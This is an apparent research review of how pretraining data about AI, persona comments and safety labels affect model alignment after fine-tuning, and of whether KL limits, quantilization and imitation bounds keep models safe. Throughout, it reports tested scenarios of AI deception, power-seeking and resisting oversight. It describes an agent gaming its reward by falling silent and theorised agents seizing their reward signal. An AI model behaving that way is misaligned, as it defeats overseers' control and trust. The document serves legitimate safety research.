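Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text (a stage called midtraining). Each model cost about $35,000, and the team could afford only one run per data mixture.

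The team trained the unfiltered model on the web text as it was. For the filtered model, they used a list of AI-related terms to remove about 9% of the documents. They trained two other models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems taking a harmful action in a high-stakes situation, and the other's described AI systems taking the safe action.

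The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The team asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
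| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The team generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question, so the results in the first column could partly reflect answers learned from those documents. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The aligned documents had just as strong an effect on these questions, but the misaligned documents had none.

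The effect may still be fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues also tried stories with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well than documents about the kinds of decisions the test covered.

With two options, a model would score 50% by guessing or by always picking the first one. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so its 45% may reflect indifference more than any inclination to misbehave. The same may be true of the 51%. The 9% is much too far from 50% for indifference to explain it.

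### Testing for a uniform shift

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. The effect of the pretraining data survived this training. When the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model with aligned documents chose it 9% of the time.

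The Bayesian account predicts, more specifically, that fine-tuning changes the log-odds by the same amount in each model. A fall from 45% to 34% is a change of −0.47 in log-odds, which would lower 9% to about 6%, but the model with aligned documents stayed at 9%. This comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of the prompt, because the base models had only been told that they were an AI. Tice and colleagues also report results with the prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is a closer match. The last column below applies the unfiltered model's change in log-odds to the other three models.

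| Pretraining data | Base model | After fine-tuning | Change in log-odds | Prediction from a uniform shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | −0.15 | – |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | +0.02 | 27.8% |
| Misaligned-AI documents | 50.8% | 26.8% | −1.04 | 47.0% |
| Aligned-AI documents | 9.2% | 12.4% | +0.33 | 8.0% |

The shift varied between models. The filtered model's difference from the prediction could be noise, since the standard errors across prompt formats are between 1 and 2 percentage points. The model with aligned documents got slightly worse, whereas the prediction was that it would get slightly better. Even so, the gap between it and the unfiltered model shrank only from 2.08 nats to 1.59, so about three quarters of the difference in the prior remained. The fraction is almost the same for the textbook questions.

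This test is rough because the figures come from rates pooled over thousands of questions. Suppose one model gives the misaligned option a probability of 50% on every question, while another gives it 5% on half of the questions and 85% on the rest, an average of 45%. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by exactly 1 on every question, the first model falls to 27% and the second only to 35%. A uniform shift can therefore reverse the order of the two models. But it cannot explain the result here, where one model's average fell and another's rose. A proper test would compare the log-odds question by question.

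Supervised fine-tuning also has no anchor, so the exact formula did not guarantee a uniform shift in this experiment. The result is still evidence about reweighting as a general description of fine-tuning, which is roughly right for the aligned documents and badly wrong for the misaligned ones.

### Why the misaligned documents seemed to help

The model pretrained with misaligned documents had the highest rate of misaligned choices before fine-tuning and the second lowest afterwards. No simple prior predicts this change in rank. Tice and colleagues, citing *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

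The Bayesian account of personas can accommodate this, because a training reply is stronger evidence when the base model distinguishes its characters more sharply. Suppose the unfiltered model gives a 45% probability to a vaguely defined misaligned character, who would write a good training reply 40% of the time, compared with 60% for an aligned character. One good reply lowers the misaligned character's probability to 35%. Now suppose the misaligned documents raise the starting probability to 51% but also define the character more clearly, so that it would write the good reply only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for the aligned one. The same reply then lowers its probability to 10%.

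Another of the team's results doesn't fit that explanation well. They trained other models with the same kinds of documents added only late in pretraining, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens after it. If the explanation were right, late documents about misaligned AI should also sharpen the distinction, but the models given those documents ended up worse than the unfiltered model (41.0%).

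| Documents and when the model saw them | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The first of these models' rate of misaligned choices dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any fine-tuning, although the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed. The team found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain this odd drop. They did only one run, so the low final rate could be due to chance.

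The late documents changed the base models more, but less of their effect survived fine-tuning. Measured as a gap in log-odds from the unfiltered model, about 77% of the aligned documents' effect survived when they were present throughout, 40% when they came only in midtraining, and 32% when they came last. The model that started at 0.9% finished slightly above the one that started at 9.2%, whereas it would have finished well below if only the base models' output probabilities mattered. Base models' weights can evidently differ in ways that don't show in their answers but determine how fine-tuning affects them.

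### How much the fine-tuning data bore on the test

Pretrained behaviour survives fine-tuning easily when the fine-tuning examples hardly concern it. The safety examples in this fine-tuning mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight worsening of the model pretrained with aligned documents to this mismatch. The mismatch also means the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer trained directly against the tested behaviour, as the leading companies do, or used reinforcement learning.

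Better ordinary training may also achieve much of the same effect. OLMo 3 7B is an open model of about the same size, and the team largely copied its fine-tuning recipe. With the same prompt, it chose the misaligned option 13.6% of the time, close to the 12.4% for the model trained with aligned documents. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time with the helpful-assistant prompt.

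The aligned documents gave no protection against strong later evidence for misalignment. The team fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and every one became broadly misaligned, with no mixture consistently better than the rest. The Bayesian account would predict this, because the aligned documents had lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by about 2 nats, while a single insecure answer added 3.9 nats in the earlier example with three characters.

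Ji and colleagues proposed that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training moves them back towards their pretrained behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their fine-tuned models on another 1.86 million conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices generally stayed where fine-tuning had left them rather than returning to the base models' levels. That result counts against elasticity, at least for training data this harmless.

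### A persona written into the pretraining text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments in the assistant's voice to the pretraining data, rather than documents about how AI systems might behave. A language model wrote the comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging their content by a constitution of 35 articles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data. Each followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies.

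The team pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The data included the comments throughout, only in the last stage, or not at all. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 examples. One test used two-option dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep the drug. The model pretrained with comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model pretrained without them.

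This advantage depended on the fine-tuning data. The answers in the 300,000 examples came from the same generator as the comments and expressed the same persona. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts instead, the values from pretraining did not appear in the dilemmas. Fine-tuning has to attach the assistant to the character that the comments created, a step they call persona binding.

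The selection of a character, as in the persona selection model, easily explains this result. Suppose the comments create a character that has a probability of only 2% and makes the safe choice 90% of the time, while all the others make it 50% of the time. The base model then makes the safe choice 50.8% of the time, barely more than the 50% of a model without the character. If fine-tuning on answers in the character's voice raises its probability to 50%, the rate rises to 70%. The other model has no such character for the same fine-tuning to make more likely. A uniform shift cannot explain the result, because if the matching answers simply added a fixed amount to the log-odds of a safe choice, they would have helped the ordinary model just as much.

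Two base models pretrained on different data can give nearly identical answers on a test and behave differently only after the same fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the base models would conclude that the change to the pretraining data had no effect.

Minder and colleagues also found direct evidence that the assistant uses content from pretraining. Its answers cite articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited it, then asked questions to which that article was relevant. The model with comments throughout still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, although it never cited one of the five. The ordinary model cited none of them, because they appeared nowhere in its training data.

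Timing mattered more here than it had for the documents about AI. A model that saw the same comments only in the last stage did about 19 points worse on the dilemmas than the model that saw them throughout, whereas in the experiments of Tice and colleagues late documents ended up almost as effective as early ones. This may be because the documents about AI dealt with decisions very like those in the test, while the comments were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalise much further from them. But the advantage of early comments was only about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

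The comments made refusals harder to get round, and including them only in the last stage was enough to do this. The models lost their refusals more easily than their values. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, they complied with between 20% and 60% of plainly harmful requests, up from about 2%. Their choices in the dilemmas also got worse, but the models that had seen comments from the start kept their lead. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data restored the refusals and reversed most of the decline in the dilemmas. Raising the share of safety examples in the original fine-tuning from zero to 60% had little effect on the dilemmas, which suggests that those examples, like the safety data in the other experiment, had little relevance to the choices tested.

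### Safety verdicts between paragraphs

In June 2026, *Beyond Safe Data* described a more mechanical change to the pretraining text. A small classifier labelled each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and the researchers inserted the label directly after the passage. They also ended the text after an unsafe label, to teach the model to stop. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this labelled text and kept the labels in fine-tuning.

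The paper mainly compares its model with an ordinary one, but the two also differ in their fine-tuning data. A better control is a model that had the same verdicts in its fine-tuning data but none in its pretraining data. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe replies, compared with 91.2% for the model that had verdicts in both phases, which raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on harmful examples, the one that had learned the habit only in fine-tuning soon lost it, while the other kept it for longer.

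This result favours pretraining, but the model with verdicts in both phases was also trained on far more of them. A fairer control would get the same number of verdicts after pretraining. The control's ability to recognise unsafe text also improved quickly with model size, up to the largest size tested, 4 billion parameters.

Even this much training did not make the behaviour permanent. In the main experiments, the developer mixed about 30 of the original examples into any new training data and began every reply with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these two protections, the rate of harmful replies after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

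*Beyond Safe Data* also shows why removing harmful text can leave harmful behaviour in the prior. In an artificial world of invented drugs, the researchers deleted every sentence that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm, but kept the sentences that listed each drug's side effects. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse requests for ways to cause harm. When the researchers supplied the first word of a reply, a model still answered such requests 30.6% of the time, because it could infer from the side effects which drug would cause the harm. Deleting the harmful side effects as well nearly eliminated these answers, but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

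### Where cognitive biases come from

Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain new models can swap the fine-tuning data of existing ones. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this to find the source of cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for every combination, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

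Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared a fine-tuning dataset, which suggests that the biases came more from the base than from the fine-tuning data. The researchers compared the groupings by silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

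The base model therefore mattered more, but a score of 0.104 is low, and neither factor sorts the models into clear groups. The two bases differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the difference in results may not be due to the data alone.

The base models showed hardly any bias. On a test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. Most of the versions with swapped data were biased in the same direction as the original fine-tuned version of their base. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. This bias would not show in the base model's answers, like the persona in the experiments of Minder and colleagues. Alternatively, base models may score near zero because they are bad at answering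 questions in the required format, and a bias can show only once a model gives coherent answers.

Abilities carry over partly, to a similar degree. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, gave them all the same fine-tuning, and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after. The correlation between a mixture's accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.59 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.49 for models with 240 million. It was strongest for science and common-sense questions, close to zero on some tests of language understanding, and negative on two benchmarks in the smaller models.

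With only nine mixtures, random variation alone could reorder those that had nearly equal scores before fine-tuning, so a weak correlation does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning overrode what pretraining had taught. The correlation between the probability a model gave its chosen answer before and after fine-tuning was 0.66 in the smaller models but only 0.41 in the larger ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the confidence of larger models more, even though it preserves their ranking on accuracy better. Because a Bayesian update acts on probabilities, this is a reason to measure them directly when testing whether a prior survives. Most of the experiments on dispositions report only which option the model chose.

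## Whether the pretrained model is a safe distribution to stay close to

If an assistant keeps much of its base model's behaviour, its safety depends partly on how safe that behaviour was. This suggests a way to make models safe, by keeping them close to a base that behaves acceptably. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Fine-tuning keeps the trained model close to the base model.
- The base model almost never acts catastrophically.
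- So the trained model almost never acts catastrophically.

A base distribution is safe if it gives catastrophic behaviour so little probability that a model kept close to it is also safe.

A base model could be safe in three senses. It is safe on average if ordinary samples from it rarely do serious harm. It is safe under selection if harm stays rare even when training favours the highest-reward samples. It is safe in unfamiliar agentic settings if harm stays rare when it acts over many steps in situations unlike its training text. Safety on average is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't guarantee the other two.

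### Small changes at most tokens

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems leaves most next-token predictions almost unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, had reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B write solutions to competition problems, then compared each model with its base at every token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds log 2, was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO training without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% after a more constrained recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

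But a few tokens can change a whole reply. Replacing a small share of the trained models' tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to the base model's level. Two models can therefore agree at 98% of token positions and still behave very differently, so a safety argument has to be based on the total divergence over a whole reply or task.

### Harm in ordinary samples

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the OLMo 3 7B base model 1,636 harmful requests from two benchmarks. It gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests and 35.4% of the AILuminate requests. The rates for the fully instruction-trained version were 3.9% and 9.8%. If "catastrophic" includes helping anyone who asks for something dangerous, the premise about the base model is false.

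The pretrained model could still be safe to stay close to when it comes to rarer behaviour, such as sabotaging oversight or seizing resources unprompted. Tice and colleagues' two-option questions don't settle this, because their unfiltered base model scored close to chance on them.

An ordinary benchmark is too small to show that catastrophic behaviour is rare enough. Even if none of the 1,636 answers had been catastrophic, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 550 (the 95% upper limit). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million samples with no catastrophes.

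*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate how often a rare event happens. Researchers modify the model so that the event happens more often, sample from the modified model, and weight each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and modified models. However, a finite set of samples can miss the rare, large errors that matter most, and the computation needed to check the estimates limited the size of the models in the study.

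### Quantilization

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, a way of choosing actions for which a safe base implies a safe agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), defines it as selecting a random action from the top n% of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. If q, the top n% written as a fraction, is 1, the agent copies the base. As q shrinks, the agent approaches one that always picks the best action the base allows.

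Write π₀(a) for the base probability of action a, and π_q(a) for the quantilizer's. Sampling from the top fraction q means discarding everything below the cut-off and dividing the remaining probabilities by q. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than π₀(a)/q. So for every action,

π_q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which the utility function may ignore entirely. If c is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

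Σ π_q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a).

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and anything else as 0, the same bound applies to the probability of catastrophe. It holds even if nobody knows which actions are catastrophic. For example, if the base causes a catastrophe once in a million actions, a quantilizer that selects from the top 1% (q = 0.01) causes one at most once in 10,000.

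The guarantee can fail if c is sometimes negative. Suppose half of the base's actions do 100 units of harm that the utility function misses, and the other half do 100 units of good that it also misses. The base's expected harm is zero, but the quantilizer might select only from the harmful half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee extends to cases where the missed benefits have an upper limit, but not otherwise.

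According to MIRI, quantilization is also optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. But the protection depends on an accurate estimate of the base's risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. The paper leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. If one apple in a million is rotten and the ranking happens to favour rotten apples, picking from the top millionth of the heap gives no protection.

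MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One danger is that the factor compounds across steps. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base. Quantilizing once over complete ten-step plans would limit the factor to 10.

Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use, has a similar guarantee. The base model writes n replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. That reply can be catastrophic only if at least one of the n is, so the probability of a catastrophic reply is at most n times the base model's.

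Carey's experiments suggest that the practical benefit of quantilizers is uneven. Agents learned three simulated tasks from human demonstrations and a flawed reward. In a pinball game, the reward was the score, which a player could run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only to maximise the flawed rewards exploited them, and quantilizers did better at the intended task in all three cases. Quantilizers were also clearly better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in one task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, which was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

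### What a limit on average divergence allows

A KL limit is much weaker than a quantilizer's bound because it restricts an average. Suppose the base model gives an event probability p and the trained model gives it probability s. The smallest KL divergence that allows this is

s·log(s/p) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − p)),

which the trained model achieves by leaving the relative probabilities within the event, and outside it, as they were. With p at one in a million and s at one half, this comes to about 6.2 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1/500 is the same distance from the base, since log 500 is also 6.2, but it could raise the event's probability only to 1 in 2,000.

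| Base probability of the event | KL needed to reach 1% | KL needed to reach 50% | Highest probability under a quantilizer with the KL in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.08 nats | 6.2 nats | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 nats | 9.7 nats | 1 in 63,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 nats | 13.1 nats | 1 in 2 million |

If the event were a million times rarer in the base model, raising its probability to 50% in the fine-tuned model would take only about twice the divergence. Raising it to 1%, which would be disastrous if the event were a real catastrophe, takes a small fraction of a nat.

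Few papers report the total divergence of real training runs in nats. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* tracks it for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics, and describes the run as being in a "low-KL regime". Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation. Ten nats are enough to raise an event's probability from one in two billion under the base model to one in two.

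Small differences per token also add up. In the mathematics experiments of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the trained model and its base preferred different tokens at roughly 250 positions per solution. An average difference of 0.04 nats across those positions would total 10 nats. Many current recipes have no anchor, so nothing in their objective limits this total.

These calculations give the worst case that a limit on divergence permits. Training shifts the model towards replies that earn reward, so it does not favour a catastrophe that earns none. The exact posterior is also safer than its KL divergence alone implies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the posterior multiplies the probability of any reply by at most exp(1/β). For β = 0.2 that is a factor of 148, so an event with a probability of one in a million stays below 1 in 6,700. For β = 0.001 the factor is exp(1000), which gives no protection.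 This protection therefore depends on bounded rewards, a fairly large β, and training that reaches the optimum.

When rewards are unbounded, a small KL divergence from the base model does not always ensure good behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true value plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls slowly, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², the base model has a one in a trillion chance of a reward above a million. Raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.00015 nats to the KL divergence. The model behaves almost exactly as before, except in the rare replies that exploit the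 error.

If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the KL penalty helps, and weakening it can produce arbitrarily high true value. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score too highly, and found only strings so improbable that producing one of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and gain hardly any reward. Staying close to the base model therefore protects well against nonsense, but less well against readable, plausible bad behaviour, which may have a base probability of one in a million or one in a billion.

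Another measure of divergence could close part of the gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence rules out unbounded growth in reward for a broad class of heavy tails. KL is the average of the log probability ratios, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average ratio, so a few enormous ratios raise it much more. For example, raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with a KL of 0.08 nats.

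### Selection in practice

Experiments on over-optimisation measure what stronger selection does to a model's quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers trained models on an imperfect proxy reward and scored them with a separate "gold" reward that stood for what people really want. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows a curve of the form

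R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, and it is back at its starting value once the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. For a given divergence, a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO and similar methods. These studies show that models get worse at moderate distances from their starting point, but they measure the quality of replies and not catastrophes.

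OLMo 3 allows a more direct test of a base model under selection, because its developers also released versions trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base. Latif and colleagues found that the base gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests on SORRY-Bench. The rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% after a mixture of tasks, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% in a version labelled "General". So selection can make the same base either safer or less safe. The versions differ in both data and objectives, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

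A base model might also look safe because it isn't competent enough to do great harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone bring down the grid.

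This matters because reward training increases competence. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% made success vastly more likely, with a total divergence of only about 7 nats. The increase is just as large for a harmful task, if the model undertakes one. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. That supports limiting capabilities in general, though it doesn't show that a KL limit restricts the right ones.

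### Imitators in new situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a KL limit can fail even when the base model learned only from people who would never take a given bad action. The base model only approximates those people, so a trained model can stay close to it and still be far from them. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, while the base model and the trained model both take it once in 1,000 cases. The KL divergence is zero from the trained model to the base and only 0.001 nats from the person to the base, but it is infinite from the trained model to the person.

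Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised base model, a Bayesian imitator. The imitator assigns every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people act a prior probability of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits, and updates on the people's recorded actions. A second agent maximises a utility function while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator, measured over the agent's whole remaining lifetime, within a budget. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal utility is dangerous because the utility function leaves out things people care about. An agent that seeks reward, for instance, might take control of the reward signal to secure reward permanently.

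The proof uses an event that has never happened. For any hypothesis about the trusted people, one can construct a second hypothesis that makes identical predictions until the event occurs and then switches to near-optimal pursuit of the utility function. The second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer because it must also describe the event, the utility function and a search for good actions, so its prior is smaller by a factor of at most 2^Δ. Since the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit all the data equally well, and the evidence has not lowered the second one's probability relative to the first.

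Once the event occurs, the imitator assigns at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the switch. An agent that makes the switch is therefore at most Δ·log 2 nats from the imitator, however long it then continues and whatever the trusted people are actually like. (The paper prints Δ/log 2, a looser bound that also holds.)

More training data hardly helps, because it only covers the simplest new events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets do not contain.

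The bound is a problem mainly for long-lived agents, because it stays fixed while an allowance per token keeps growing. A program for the search, the utility function and the event might easily take 500 bits, or 347 nats. At 0.001 nats per token, an agent would reach that after 347,000 tokens. The theorem does not show that small budgets are dangerous. The idealised imitator is also impossible to compute, and it is uncertain how closely real networks match its bias towards short programs.

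### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with the Mixtral-8x7B base model writing the student's lines. The agent earned more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference for the KL limit. An ordinary per-token KL penalty was hard to tune because it stopped affecting the agent's behaviour once the agent found a high-reward strategy, so the team built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

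With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silent turns, after which the base model itself continued the silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

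If an agent always fell silent and its KL divergence from the base model was 10 nats, the base model would have to fall silent in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers do so that often, and conclude that the agent exploited the probability that the base model still assigns to simple patterns. They did not count such conversations in the training data. Base models also tend to get stuck in repetition, which could explain the result without any Bayesian reasoning about new events.

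In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. A low average divergence per token is therefore a poor sign of safety. But silence is a mild failure, and the experiment doesn't show that a near-optimal strategy is simple, which the theorem requires. The experiment does confirm that an agent can use its budget early and then rely on the base model to continue the behaviour.

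### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives "approve" 0.7 and "reject" 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The pessimistic imitator approves with probability 0.5, rejects with probability 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

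If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. Any agent within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the person. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so an agent within any finite number of nats of the imitator never takes it. The set contains the correct hypothesis with high probability if the threshold for excluding hypotheses is low enough, and requests for help become rare over time.

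This solves the problem of imperfect imitation, but it still limits only the average divergence. If the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible, a limit of 6.2 nats still allows the agent an even chance of doing it. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator in a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. The agent would also need people available to answer it, and staying close to human behaviour could limit what it achieves.

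### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

A base model could also be unsafe because it predicts too well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world that produces its training text. Prompting conditions this predictor on an observation, and fine-tuning can do the same, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If a developer asks for work far better than people produce, the predictor has to infer who or what would have written it. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 almost certainly had human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong one almost certainly came from a computer.

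Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a malign superintelligent AI already existing, and such an AI would plant whatever document the developer asks for. If the probability that people would write the document is one in a million, the odds are 100 to 1 that the AI wrote it, but if that probability is 1 in 10, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a person did. A request therefore becomes dangerous when people are less likely to write the document than the AI is to exist.

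A model that imitates a malign superintelligence can cause harm without being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, even with only human abilities. The training text doesn't have to contain any writing by a malign AI either, since the model only needs to assign some probability to such an AI existing.

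They find problems with several remedies. A developer could remove AI-written text from the training data, but a superintelligence might get people to write what it wants. A developer could also ask for research from a world where a disaster has halted AI progress, but a superintelligence might already exist in that world. The most cautious option is to ask only for work that people could plausibly have done, but this gives up the greatest benefits.

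The argument depends on whether language models infer an author for everything they write. Reward training makes successful attempts more likely, whatever produced them, and a model may gradually get better at mathematics without any change in the character it seems to have. The experiments on emergent misalignment give the argument some support, since models do seem to infer something about a character from narrow evidence, but the evidence in those cases was bad conduct. None of the experiments shows that excellent work alone leads a model to behave like a malign AI.

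Quantilizing over a language model raises a similar concern. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the guarantee then no longer compares the agent with people, and that selecting for very capable actions makes the sample more likely to come from a misaligned agent.

### The case for staying close

Staying close to the pretrained model preserves good behaviour as well as bad. Base models have learned to continue a refusal once it has begun, and they contain helpful human characters that resemble the Assistant. Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting text written only by humans, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe. Although they warn of risks, they consider carefully conditioning a predictor the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model.

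A KL limit is also better than some other limits, such as one on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a trained model take an action 1% of the time even if the base would never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the flawed utility gain probability. A KL limit at least rules out actions the base would never take, and making a very improbable action likely uses up a lot of the allowed divergence.

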